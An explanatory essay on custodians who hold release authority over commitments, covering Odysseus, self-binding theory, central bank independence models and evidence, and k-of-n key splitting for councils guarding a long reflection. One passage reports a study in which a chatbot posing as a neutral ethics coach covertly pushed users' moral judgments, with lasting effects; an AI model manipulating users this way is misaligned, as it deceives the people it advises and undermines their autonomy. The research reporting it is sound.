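# Custodians of a Commitment and Who Guards Them

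## What a custodian of a commitment is

People and states sometimes restrict their own later choices, and some put another person or a small body in charge of the restriction. The standard example comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to a meadow where the bones of earlier visitors lie in a heap. The goddess Circe tells him how to hear the song and survive. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs to be freed. When he hears the song he wants to stay, and he signals with his eyebrows for the crew to untie him. Two of them tighten the ropes instead. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and free him.

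A *commitment* is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices, such as the ropes that tie Odysseus to the mast and his order to the crew not to untie him. A *custodian* is a person or small body, distinct from the bound party, whose job is to keep the commitment in force. The crew are custodians, and because Odysseus cannot reach the knots, they also hold the *release authority*, the power to lift or relax a commitment. They can make two kinds of mistake. A *false release* lifts a commitment that should have stayed in force, as when the crew untie him while he can still hear the Sirens. A *false refusal* keeps a commitment that should have ended, as when they leave him on the mast for the rest of the voyage, or row on while he tries to warn them of a rock that only he has noticed.

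The wax is a case of *shielding*, which means limiting what custodians see or whom they talk to, so that they are harder to manipulate. It makes a false release less likely but a false refusal more likely, because the crew can't easily tell a nod that warns of a rock from one that asks them to untie Odysseus. Homer does not explain how the crew know that the singing is over. Presumably they go by the distance from the island, so they decide without weighing anything Odysseus has heard. That matters because the Sirens offer more than pleasure. The Dickinson College Commentaries on the Greek text point out that the Sirens promise special knowledge, and the listener is supposed to go home wiser. Odysseus could have sincerely said from the mast that he had learned something and changed his mind.

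### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling and the social theorist Jon Elster did much to turn the story into a theory. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) proposed that people manage their later selves much as they would manage someone else, by putting the alarm clock across the room or asking a friend to police their smoking. Restricting one's own choices in this way is unusual, because most people usually prefer more options to fewer, as Elster notes in his chapter *Ulysses Revisited*.

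In a later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) separated the exception from ordinary changes of mood. Someone with no appetite after breakfast can still order dinner sensibly, because they want their evening preferences to govern the evening. But someone who asks for a hotel room without a television wants to frustrate a preference they know they will have. In *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, Elster (1994) named two sources of this kind of conflict: sudden passion that overrides considered judgement, and dynamic inconsistency, which is roughly an inability to stick to past plans when the time comes to carry them out.

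Schelling's hardest example is Captain Ahab, in a film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg, and he begs them not to. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. He later doubted that thanks prove anything, because the man who gives them is no longer in pain. He also considered a patient who pleads at night to die and at midday to live. He described the bystander as having to weigh the error of believing the plea to die when the plea to live is the true one against the opposite error. But he allowed that both selves may be authentic, in which case the bystander has to deal fairly with two sets of interests rather than discover one true wish.

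This difficulty also affects false release and false refusal, because both definitions contain the word "should", and the bound party may apply one standard before the temptation, another during it and a third afterwards. The custodian of a drunk man's car keys has an easy job, because the man's sober judgments the evening before and the morning after nearly always agree. The job is much harder when the commitment is meant to last so long that nobody can say which later self's judgment to trust.

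### Three ways to end a commitment

Some commitments end by an automatic rule. Schelling's example is the "Christmas saving" account, in which the customer makes weekly deposits and the bank keeps the money until a date in November. Nobody has to judge when to release the money, and the customer has nobody to plead with. Schelling also imagined a brain implant that would kill its owner after a stroke above a set severity, and guessed that people would find it more attractive if it needed no action from the owner at the time. Automatic rules can work badly when something happens that their designers did not foresee. Writing about monetary policy, Elster argued that a simple mechanical rule leaves too little room to adjust, while a rule that gave the best response to every contingency would be impossibly complex.

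Other commitments last until the bound party decides otherwise. A New Year's resolution works this way, and the law treats any promise to oneself the same way. As Schelling explained, the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, so someone who promises himself never to smoke can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. A weight-loss resort in America cannot legally hold a guest who asks to leave, whatever the guest agreed to on arrival. Bound parties know their own circumstances and will rarely stay bound for no reason, but the person who is tempted is also the one who can grant the release. A mandatory delay, such as a second reading of a bill, helps only if the impulse passes before the delay ends.

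An automatic rule can become this kind of commitment if the party it binds can rewrite it. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limit* treats presidential term limits as a country's commitment not to keep a popular leader. It finds that presidents in consolidated democracies observe the limits remarkably often, and argues that a fixed term is very likely easier to enforce because it is clear. Even so, many presidents have stayed in office past their terms, mostly by amending the constitution.

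The remaining possibility is that a third party, the custodian, decides. Schelling sketched a legal innovation that would allow this, a contract whose signer could not release the other side from its terms. An example is "You may keep me in a cell until I have gone thirty days without smoking." When the signer screams to get out, somebody has to find out why. If it is only about cigarettes, the authorities certify that the contract is running as intended and ignore the screaming.

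Unlike a calendar, a custodian can check whether a person has a good reason to break a vow or only a craving. Schelling listed events that could make a sensible vow pointless or harmful: a smoker learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, a harmless tobacco comes on the market, or a person who asked the state to revoke her driving licence needs to drive in an emergency. A smoker who craves a cigarette has every reason to claim that one of these events has happened. Schelling also cited Rebecca Dresser's legal analysis of a real proposal along these lines, under which psychiatric patients would authorize a psychiatrist to commit them during a later episode, even if they refused at the time.

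The drawback is that the custodian, who now holds the authority to release someone from the commitment, can fail. The custodian needs a reason to care. A lender will chase a debt, but Schelling pointed out that nobody has an interest in whether he does his twenty push-ups before breakfast. A custodian who does care may care about the wrong things. Elster worried that constitutional courts and central banks "may run amok", because constitutional scholars and central bankers fairly often belong to sectarian schools of thought. A rigid central bank governor can create unemployment, and a dogmatic court can hold up reforms that a country badly needs. His American examples, the "Reagan judges", are contentious, but he asked readers to accept only that dogmatic judges sometimes appear, which is hard to deny. One response is to tolerate occasional failures. Elster preferred to look for checks on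 the checks, which leads to Juvenal's question of who guards the guardians.

### When the bound party is a society

The comparison between Ulysses and a state is at least as old as Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Spinoza wrote that kings instruct their judges to apply the law even against the king. He argued that judges who refuse an unlawful royal command are obeying the king's lasting decrees, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him. Elster's early work took the comparison seriously and gave independent central banks and periodic elections as examples of a society binding itself.

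He later withdrew much of this. Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, credited the change to a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and noted that even Ulysses put wax in other people's ears.

Elster's *Ulises revisitado*, a fuller self-criticism, gives examples. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent, and the king had no part in writing that clause. A 51 percent majority that expects to lose its lead can, while it still has the votes, require 67 percent for any reversal. Both look like self-restraint only if one treats the whole country as a single person. Elster also pointed out that an individual can hand a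 decision to institutions outside his control, but a society can do this only through international bodies with powers of enforcement. Constitutions therefore make change difficult but rarely impossible. He did accept some cases as real self-binding, as when Hungary's constituent assembly deliberately created a court in 1989–90 that could strike down parliament's laws.

Legal theorists still argue about this. According to *Constitutional precommitment* (2009), which tries to reopen the debate, the mainstream view is that Jeremy Waldron refuted Stephen Holmes's defence of constitutional limits as restrictions that democracies impose on themselves. Whoever is right, Elster's doubts change what a custodian can say to the people it restrains. The crew could tell Odysseus that he had asked to be restrained, but the custodians of a constitution often restrain people who were born after it was adopted,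 and for them the founders' intention is a weaker argument. Such a custodian needs a defensible way to release people from the commitment as well as a way to enforce it.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a commitment on a much larger scale, the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps. The post *What is existential security* describes it as the second of three phases in Ord's book *The Precipice*. Humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and then acts on its conclusions. MacAskill argues for waiting because earlier generations accepted as common sense things that now seem horrifying, and people today are very probably making similar mistakes, which a civilization that spread to the stars would carry with it (Aird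 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). Proposed lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years, according to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ordinary life would continue in the meantime. Ord asks only that humanity be confident enough in the broad aim before each step that could permanently fix a large part of the future.

AI systems may well do much of the thinking. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill expected people to trust AI advisers more over time and hand over more of their decisions to them, while a handful of companies decide how those advisers use their discretion. Such advisers could help considerably. *AI as IA* (2025) describes one proposed adviser that would work out what a person's stated values imply, and another that would question the person as Socrates did. MacAskill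 favours AI that helps people reflect over AI that promotes a particular moral theory.

A user may not be able to tell which of the two they are getting. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach and secretly push each user's rating of an immoral act against their initial leaning within five minutes. The shifts lasted. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also reports that language models with a built-in moral outlook change their users' moral inclinations.

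Suppose humanity commits itself to take no irreversible step until it has reflected enough. No set date marks that point, and a vote would ask people whether their advisers had guided them well after those advisers had spent years shaping their views. These problems are the argument for a council of human custodians, whose consent each irreversible step would need. Some AI theorists have imagined a similar safeguard, a "Last Judge" with a single veto over the outcome. The council might follow a *threshold rule*, under which a step needs the agreement of at least k of n custodians.

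Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for handing decisions over to AIs, because AI could come to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and because humans who heard the right answer to a moral question might neither believe it nor act on it. For human custodians, this would mean false refusal on an enormous scale, and a council that could not follow the reasoning put to it would be especially prone to it. But the essay would hand over only to AIs that have no hidden schemes, stay willing to revise their values, and have proved themselves on smaller decisions. Custodians would therefore serve a shorter term, but they would still be needed to judge when the AIs meet those conditions, and so would hold release authority over the largest step, the handover itself.

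Custodians fail in three main ways:

- Capture: an interested party controls them through appointment, removal, reward or threat.
- Drift: they move gradually away from the founding purpose, with no outsider in control.
- Targeted persuasion: somebody fits arguments to particular custodians in order to change their decision.

A threshold rule protects well against custodians who go wrong one at a time, but it does little against a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or argument makes many of them fail together. The Sirens' song could have caused such a failure among Odysseus's rowers if they hadn't had wax in their ears.

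## Why a central bank board can keep a promise that a government cannot

A government can need custodians even if its aims never change, unlike Odysseus, who needed them because the song would change what he wanted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built there, but once the houses are up, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government can announce that it will never build a levee, but people who understand its position will build houses anyway, because they know it will protect the houses once they exist. Only a law against building on the plain will stop them. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that policy have much less reason to invent.

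Economists call a plan *time inconsistent* when it is the best plan in advance but stops being the best once other people have acted on it. Elster calls this problem "dynamic inconsistency" and names it, along with passion, as a reason for self-binding. It requires no weakness of will. The policymakers in Kydland and Prescott's model agree on what is good for society and consider the whole future each time they decide. They still do worse than they could, because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how expectations of tomorrow's policy affect what people do today.

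### Inflation that buys nothing

The best-known application is to money. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed a short example of Kydland and Prescott's into a game between a policymaker and the public. They wrote it in terms of unemployment, but a version with output is easier to follow. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, y output measured from its normal level, and ε a random shock that averages zero. Then

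y = π − πᵉ + ε

Unexpected inflation raises output because wages are already fixed, so labour becomes cheap for firms. Society's loss is

L = π² + λ(y − k)²

where λ is the weight that society puts on output and k is the output it would like. Barro and Gordon's reason for an ambitious target is that taxes and unemployment benefits hold employment below the efficient level, so k is above zero.

The public forms its expectation, the shock arrives, and then the government chooses inflation. By that time πᵉ is fixed, so the government minimizes its loss by setting

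π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ)

The public also knows this formula. If people's forecasts are right on average, πᵉ must equal λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which means that expected inflation and average inflation are both λk. Average output is zero, the same as it would have been with no inflation, because inflation doesn't surprise people on average.

Suppose λ = 1 and k = 2, and leave out the shock for now. If everyone expects zero inflation and the government delivers it, output stays at zero and the loss is 4. If the government creates inflation of 1 instead, output rises to 1 and the loss falls to 2, so sensible people won't expect zero. But if they expect 1, the government's best choice is 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it is 1.75. Expected and chosen inflation are equal only at 2, where the loss is 8, twice what it would be if the government could keep its promise of zero inflation. The government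 can't easily change course by then, because choosing zero inflation while people expect 2 would lower output to −2 and raise the loss to 16.

The model is very simple, but the problem also arises in more realistic ones. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and Yared, puts a central bank that cannot commit itself into a standard modern model of the economy and finds a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting.

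### A banker who is stricter than the public

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the model, this banker minimizes the same loss but with a lower weight on output, λ′ instead of λ. The same steps as before give average inflation of λ′k, and the public knows that a stricter banker means lower inflation.

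The drawback is that the banker also does less about shocks. Output moves by ε/(1 + λ′), so a banker with a low λ′ lets most of a recession run its course. If σ² is the variance of the shock, society's expected loss, measured with its own weight λ, is

λk² + (λ′k)² + σ²(λ + λ′²)/(1 + λ′)²

The first term comes from wanting more output than any policy can deliver on average, and no choice of banker changes it. The second is the cost of average inflation, and the third is the cost of the shocks. With λ = 1, k = 2 and σ² = 1, the results are:

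| Banker's weight on output (λ′) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Expected social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 2.00 | 50% | 8.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 80% | 4.93 |
| 0.14 (about the best) | 0.28 | 88% | 4.86 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0 | 100% | 5.00 |

Most of the gain comes from appointing a banker who is clearly stricter on inflation than the public, but Rogoff showed that the ideal banker's weight on inflation is large and finite. A banker who gives output no weight (λ′ = 0) behaves exactly like a law that fixes inflation at zero whatever happens. Giving that banker a little concern for output softens every recession, and the resulting small departures from zero inflation do almost no harm.

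Looking back in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), Rogoff described the choice as a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. His example of too little flexibility was Milton Friedman's wish to write a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. Friedman did not foresee that changes in payment systems would make demand for money unstable, and Rogoff thinks such a clause would have been a mistake.

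The economist Carl Walsh suggested in 1995 that a government could keep a banker with ordinary preferences and change the incentives instead, with a contract that penalizes the banker for each point of inflation. In the example, a penalty of 4 per point cancels the temptation. Average inflation falls to zero, the banker still absorbs half of each shock, and the expected loss is 4.5, lower than under any banker in the table. The contract works only if both sides accept the inflation figure and the penalty is imposed by the government, which gains from surprise inflation.

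### A release clause with a price

Rogoff's banker can be too rigid in a crisis. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) let the government keep the power to dismiss the banker, but with a fixed penalty for using it. In the terms used so far, this power is release authority.

If overriding the banker with λ′ = 0.25 adds 4 units to the government's loss, the government won't override in a normal period. It would like more inflation than the banker allows, but the gain from overriding would be less than 4. After a shock of −3, the banker would choose inflation of 1.1, while the government would choose 2.75 and reduce society's loss by about 5.4. Since that is more than 4, the government would override. The banker anticipates this and raises inflation to about 1.34, just enough that the government would no longer gain by overriding, so the government never has to use its power.

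With these numbers, the banker gives way only when the shock is below about −2.2, which happens in roughly one period in 75 if shocks follow a normal distribution. Nobody has to define an emergency in advance or certify that one has begun. But the result depends on the penalty for overriding the banker. If there is no penalty, the banker always gives way and the expected loss returns to 8.5. If overriding is impossible, society is left with Rogoff's banker in even the most severe crisis. A low penalty allows overrides that should not happen, and a high one prevents some that should. Rogoff thinks central banks made the second mistake in 2008, and that their slowness to set aside their usual rules helped make the recession longer and deeper.

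The government is also tempted to use the override clause in slumps but hardly ever in booms, because it wants higher output than normal even in good times. A release clause held by the bound party will mostly relax the commitment, and the penalty for using it has to allow for that.

### Do independent central banks lower inflation?

Governments widely adopted the idea. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) reports 266 reforms to the legal independence of central banks between 1985 and 2012, 77 percent of which increased it. It is harder to establish whether these reforms worked than their popularity suggests.

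The first studies, in the early 1990s, scored each country's central bank law for independence and compared the scores with inflation. Countries with more independent banks generally had lower inflation. But the scores hardly varied over time, so researchers could only compare one country with another. Countries with independent banks may differ from the rest in many other ways, and some later studies that accounted for more national characteristics found no relationship.

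Causation may also run from inflation to independence. Baumann and colleagues cite evidence that between 1990 and 2003 the largest increases in independence came in countries that had started with high inflation and little independence. After years of rising prices, the public may come to hate inflation, and the government may then both make the central bank independent and control prices in other ways. Lenders such as the International Monetary Fund have also pressed for independence, often along with other policies. Several researchers tried to address this problem with instrumental variables, which affect inflation only through their effect on independence, but could not find strong ones.

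Baumann and colleagues built an explicit causal model and used machine learning to estimate how inflation would differ if countries had independent central banks for many years. They found no strong support for the claim that long independence necessarily lowers inflation. This does not show that independence has no effect, but it is a reason not to treat the early correlations between independence and low inflation as proof.

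The largest recent study, *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025), is more favourable. It used a legal index for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, a period with 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. It estimated that moving from the lowest quarter of the index to the highest would eventually lower annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and about 10.3 points in a developing one. The effects took years to appear, which makes sense if people wait to see whether a new law changes anything. An instrumental-variable version gave similar results. According to a later abstract of the paper, the findings also hold when reforming countries are compared with non-reforming ones, and under a method from the same family as the one Baumann and colleagues used.

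The raw figures look even more impressive, with inflation averaging about 10.2 percent before a country's largest reform and 5.2 percent after it. But the "before" group includes countries that never reformed, and inflation fell across much of the world over the same decades. Critics quoted in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) point to globalisation and the calm decades before the 2007 financial crisis as other possible causes. Rogoff replies that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped, but that the timing of when different countries brought inflation down points mainly to independence. He helped to invent the idea he is defending, but his timing argument is reasonable.

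Romelli (2025) studied an intermediate step and found that reforms make central banks more disciplined about creating money, though large reforms take ten years to have their full effect. This supports the theory's account of how independence works but does not independently confirm it, because the study shares an author, a sample size and a period with the larger one. Evidence from within a single country is more helpful. *Long run inflation* (Romelli 2025), a set of slides, summarizes two studies in which political pressure on the US Federal Reserve was associated with higher prices and little real gain, much as Barro and Gordon's model predicts.

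Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, and probably by more over a decade than over a year. The size of the effect is much less certain. Earlier work found the effect mainly in rich countries, while the newest work finds a larger effect in poor ones.

### Can the government take the power back?

Even if independence works, it is not obvious why a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation would keep a promise to leave the central bank alone. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the inconsistency. Rogoff recalls that referees objected to his original paper on similar grounds, calling an independent central bank a veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked.

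In the worked example, people expect inflation of 0.5 when the λ′ = 0.25 banker is in charge. Once they have agreed their wages, the government could dismiss the banker and choose 1.25 instead, which would cut that period's loss from 4.25 to about 3.1 even without a shock. If the penalty for dismissing the banker is smaller than this reduction of about 1.1, the banker's promise is no more credible than the government's own. Governments do take powers back. About a fifth of the reforms in the data, 95 in all, reduced independence.

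McCallum also argued, more optimistically, that nothing forces a central bank to give in to the temptation, so it can refuse. In *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England, King (2004) called this the "just do it" view and objected that it cannot explain why some countries manage to refuse and others don't. A bank that deals with the public year after year does have a reason to protect its reputation. In the model in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), concern for reputation produces results between those of discretion and those of the ideal rule. The more heavily the policymaker discounts the future, the closer the results are to those of discretion.

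Most people who reply to the relocation argument try to explain what makes it hard for a government to take the power back. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, pointed to political institutions that make renegotiating the arrangement slow, unrewarding or impossible, and gave the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. Its statute is part of a treaty that no single government can rewrite, which fits Elster's remark that a society can put a decision out of its own reach only through international bodies. In other models, delegation holds because several politicians with different interests would all have to agree to reverse it. Courts matter too, as the US Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on removing officials show. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, whose reply King reports, observed that the barrier need not be permanent. If undoing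 the arrangement takes longer than the typical wage contract, people can renegotiate their wages before the inflation arrives, so the government gains nothing from trying to surprise them.

These replies assume that dismissing a custodian is harder than breaking an ordinary promise. Perino's *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (2008) dropped that assumption. In his model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a public project, but would rather not pay once the work is finished. It can write the promise into law at a cost, and repealing the law costs the same amount, so the firm believes the promise only if the payment is no larger than the cost of repeal. Handing the payment decision to an official requires the same kind of law at the same cost.

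If everyone knows from the start what the project is worth, the official adds nothing and McCallum is right. But if its value is uncertain, the official can pay less for a project that turns out to be a poor one. The law then causes fewer bad payments, so the government is willing to spend more on making it hard to repeal. Delegation therefore strengthens the promise indirectly. This works only if the official responds at least somewhat to new information, because an official who ignored it would be no better than the fixed rule.

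King thought it impossible and undesirable to bind future collective decisions, because no one can list everything that later generations will learn. In his view, the best available arrangement is an institution with a clear purpose and some discretion, which does part of the learning itself. Law can make such an institution harder to abolish, but it can't replace public support. King cited a survey in which 90 percent of Germans born before 1940 agreed that controlling inflation was one of the most important tasks of economic policy, compared with 51 percent of those born from 1950 onwards. The older group was much closer to the hyperinflation of the 1920s. As a recent example of a commitment among governments that did not hold, he cited European finance ministers' decision to suspend the deficit procedure against France and Germany.

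### What a custodian of moral reflection would lack

Part of this also applies to the council that might guard a long reflection. A promise to take no irreversible step is useful partly because a group that believes its rivals will be held back has less reason to grab a permanent advantage first, just as people who expect no levees don't build on the flood plain. There is also a case for custodians who are more cautious than the public but still open to evidence.

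How much more cautious the custodians should be is a separate question. The best λ′ in the example was about 0.14, and it depended on society's weight on output, its target and the size of the shocks. Economists can use data to argue about those quantities, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how tempting a premature step will be, or how often a civilization will have good reason to end its reflection early.

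A central bank also has a measurable target. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, and anyone can compare them with the bank's promise. Walsh's contract needs such a figure to set the penalty, and the public needs one to tell a strict banker from a lax one. Moral progress has no comparable index, so if the council refuses a step, no published number will show whether it prevented a catastrophe or blocked something good. Its critics and defenders could disagree about that indefinitely.

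Lohmann's override clause would be hard to copy for a different reason. It works because the government's willingness to accept the penalty for an override is a fair signal of a real emergency, since an override is worth more in a deeper recession. People who want to end a long reflection might accept a heavy penalty because they have learned something important or because somebody has persuaded them of something false, and they would accept the same penalty in either case.

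A central bank also gets regular feedback. It sets interest rates several times a year, sees what happens and can correct a mistake at the next meeting. This repetition lets it build a reputation, and lets researchers compare 155 countries over half a century, though they still disagree about the size of the effect. The council might rule on only a handful of steps over centuries, with no second planet for comparison, and it could not undo a step it had wrongly consented to.

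## How many custodians must agree, on what condition, and after what delay

A council that rules on only a few irreversible steps has little chance to improve its voting rule by trial and error, so it has to choose the rule in advance. A release rule determines, based on votes, evidence and time, whether a commitment is lifted or stays in force. It can make release too easy or too hard, and most changes that make one error less likely make the other more likely.

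The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) ran into the second error in 2025. Its members voted online from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers, according to Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots so that nobody could read the result unless all three trustees used their private keys. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", voided the election and started another on 21 November. It also promised to require only two of the three keys and to give trustees a written procedure. Yung resigned as trustee. IACR now lists a president for 2026 to 2028, so the second vote evidently produced a result.

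The association required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude. heise online's *WTF* suggests that the cryptographers considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

### How to split a key

Cryptographers have long known how to avoid this trap. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. For two custodians out of three, it works like this:

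1. Take the secret, say 5, and pick a random number, say 3.
2. Draw the line y = 5 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret.
3. Give the three custodians the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14.
4. When two custodians agree to act, they draw the line through their two points and read off its height at 0.

A custodian acting alone has only one point and can't work out the secret, because a line through that point can have any height at 0. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no clue to the secret's size. If the rule calls for three custodians, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. In general, if k custodians must agree, the curve is a polynomial of degree k − 1.

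Whoever splits a secret with Shamir's scheme knows the secret, which is a problem if the aim is to trust nobody. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on trustees in elections, describes how to avoid relying on such a person. Each trustee invents a secret and uses Shamir's scheme to split it among the others. Each then adds up the shares they have received, and the total is their share of a joint key that nobody has seen whole. Three trustees around a table can get the same protection with less mathematics if each makes a key and gives a copy to the neighbour on the left. Any two trustees then hold all three keys between them.

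When a commitment outlasts its first custodians, it helps that trustees can remove departing members and admit new ones. They can also refresh their shares by adding new random shares of zero, which leaves the secret unchanged but forces a thief who has stolen fewer than k shares to start again. A council that has already lost too many working members can't repair itself in these ways.

The mathematics guarantees only that k people took part. It has nothing to do with whether they were right to.

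### The two error rates

Let p be the chance that a custodian is corrupt, meaning that he or she will vote for a release that should not happen. Assume for now that custodians go wrong independently of one another. The chance that exactly j of the n custodians are corrupt is C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from n. A false release needs at least k corrupt custodians, so

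P(false release) = the sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n

Now let q be the chance that a custodian is unavailable when a release ought to happen, because of illness, death or a lost key. *Deadlock*, a false refusal that happens because too few custodians can act, needs at least n − k + 1 absences:

P(deadlock) = the sum of C(n, j) qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from n − k + 1 to n

Suppose there are three custodians and both p and q are 5%. If all three must agree, a false release requires all three to be corrupt, with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Deadlock requires only one absence, with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. If two are enough, false release and deadlock each require at least two failures, and each has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance of an event that corrupts every custodian at once.

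| Rule | False release | Deadlock | False release with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 16.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Whether to require two or three custodians to agree depends on how harmful each error is. Moving from two to three lowers the chance of a false release by about 0.71 percentage points and raises the chance of a deadlock by about 13.5 points. If good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring the third is worthwhile only when a false release is more than 19 times as harmful as a deadlock. For the IACR, a deadlock meant another month of voting and some embarrassment, while a false release could have exposed how members had voted. For a step that settles the future of a civilization, a false release seems easily more than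 19 times as harmful, provided that the deadlock is temporary.

The IACR's new rule lets any two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent, as readers commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed out. One of them recommended requiring three of five trustees. A k-of-n rule withstands k − 1 colluders and n − k lost keys. Instead of lowering the threshold, the association would have done better to add a fourth trustee and still require three, which would have stopped two trustees from colluding and survived the loss of Yung's key.

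### Why more members may not help

With independent failures, larger councils do remarkably well. Going from two of three to five of nine cuts both errors by a factor of more than 200. (The threshold has to rise with the membership. Two of five would triple the risk of false release compared with two of three.)

If a common-cause failure happens with probability c, and independent failures cause a false release with probability F, the total probability of a false release is c + (1 − c)F. With c at 2%, the total is about 2.0% when all three members must agree and about 2.7% when two are enough. Requiring unanimity still lowers the total by about 0.7 of a percentage point, as it did before, so the choice between two and three hardly changes. But no threshold or number of extra members can bring the total below 2%. Once a council is reasonably large, the only way to make it much safer is to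 make common-cause failures rarer.

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem rests on the same arithmetic and has the same weakness. Suppose each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and jurors make their mistakes independently. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a jury of three, 75% in a jury of 11 and 98% in a jury of 101.

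Both assumptions matter. If jurors are right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so enlarging a council whose members are usually wrong about moral questions makes it less reliable. And if there is a 10% chance that all the jurors make the same tempting mistake, a jury of any size can be right at most 90% of the time. A hundred custodians who get their facts from the same AI adviser may be little more reliable than one.

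Election trustees can easily lose their independence in practice. Benaloh and colleagues report that trustees typically all run identical software and often press the buttons they are told to press. In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in the 2022 general election, under a system that required several of them to cooperate. Someone else had installed the software on their devices. The election administrator controlled the safes that held the devices, and backup copies of the keys were kept in the same safe. A dishonest administrator would therefore have had few obstacles.

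Switzerland's postal service does better in one respect, because it keeps four keys on four machines with four different operating systems, so a flaw in one system should not expose them all. But diversity protects only against the causes of failure that its designers thought of. The teams that run the machines all seem to work for Swiss Post, so an order from management could reach every one of them.

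The threshold can also be weaker than it looks. Benaloh and colleagues describe a published protocol in which two dishonest trustees out of three could secretly choose the key, although the rule called for all three. The protocol's designers had overlooked that its security depended on an honest majority.

### Votes that happen more than once

The error rates so far are for a single vote, but the custodians of a long commitment will vote many times. If absences are temporary and independent, a unanimous council of three has only about a 0.3% chance of being short of a member at three meetings in a row, so most deadlocks turn into delays. Yung's key was an exception because it was lost permanently, so waiting could not have resolved the deadlock.

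The risk of a false release, by contrast, grows with every attempt, because one success is enough. Suppose the supporters of a bad proposal bring it back every year for a century, and the chance of corruption is independent each year. If two of three custodians had to agree, the probability that they would wrongly approve it at least once would be about 52%. If all three had to agree, it would be 1.2%. This is a good argument for combining a high threshold with frequent meetings and quick replacement of lost members, which keeps deadlocks short without making release easy.

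Even a unanimity rule fails if a common cause sways every custodian at once. If the chance of that is 2% each year, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is about 87%. The true figure could be higher, because people who try again each year can learn which arguments work. A rule can bar a rejected proposal for ten years, or readmit it only with new evidence, but this also delays good proposals that the council rejected by mistake.

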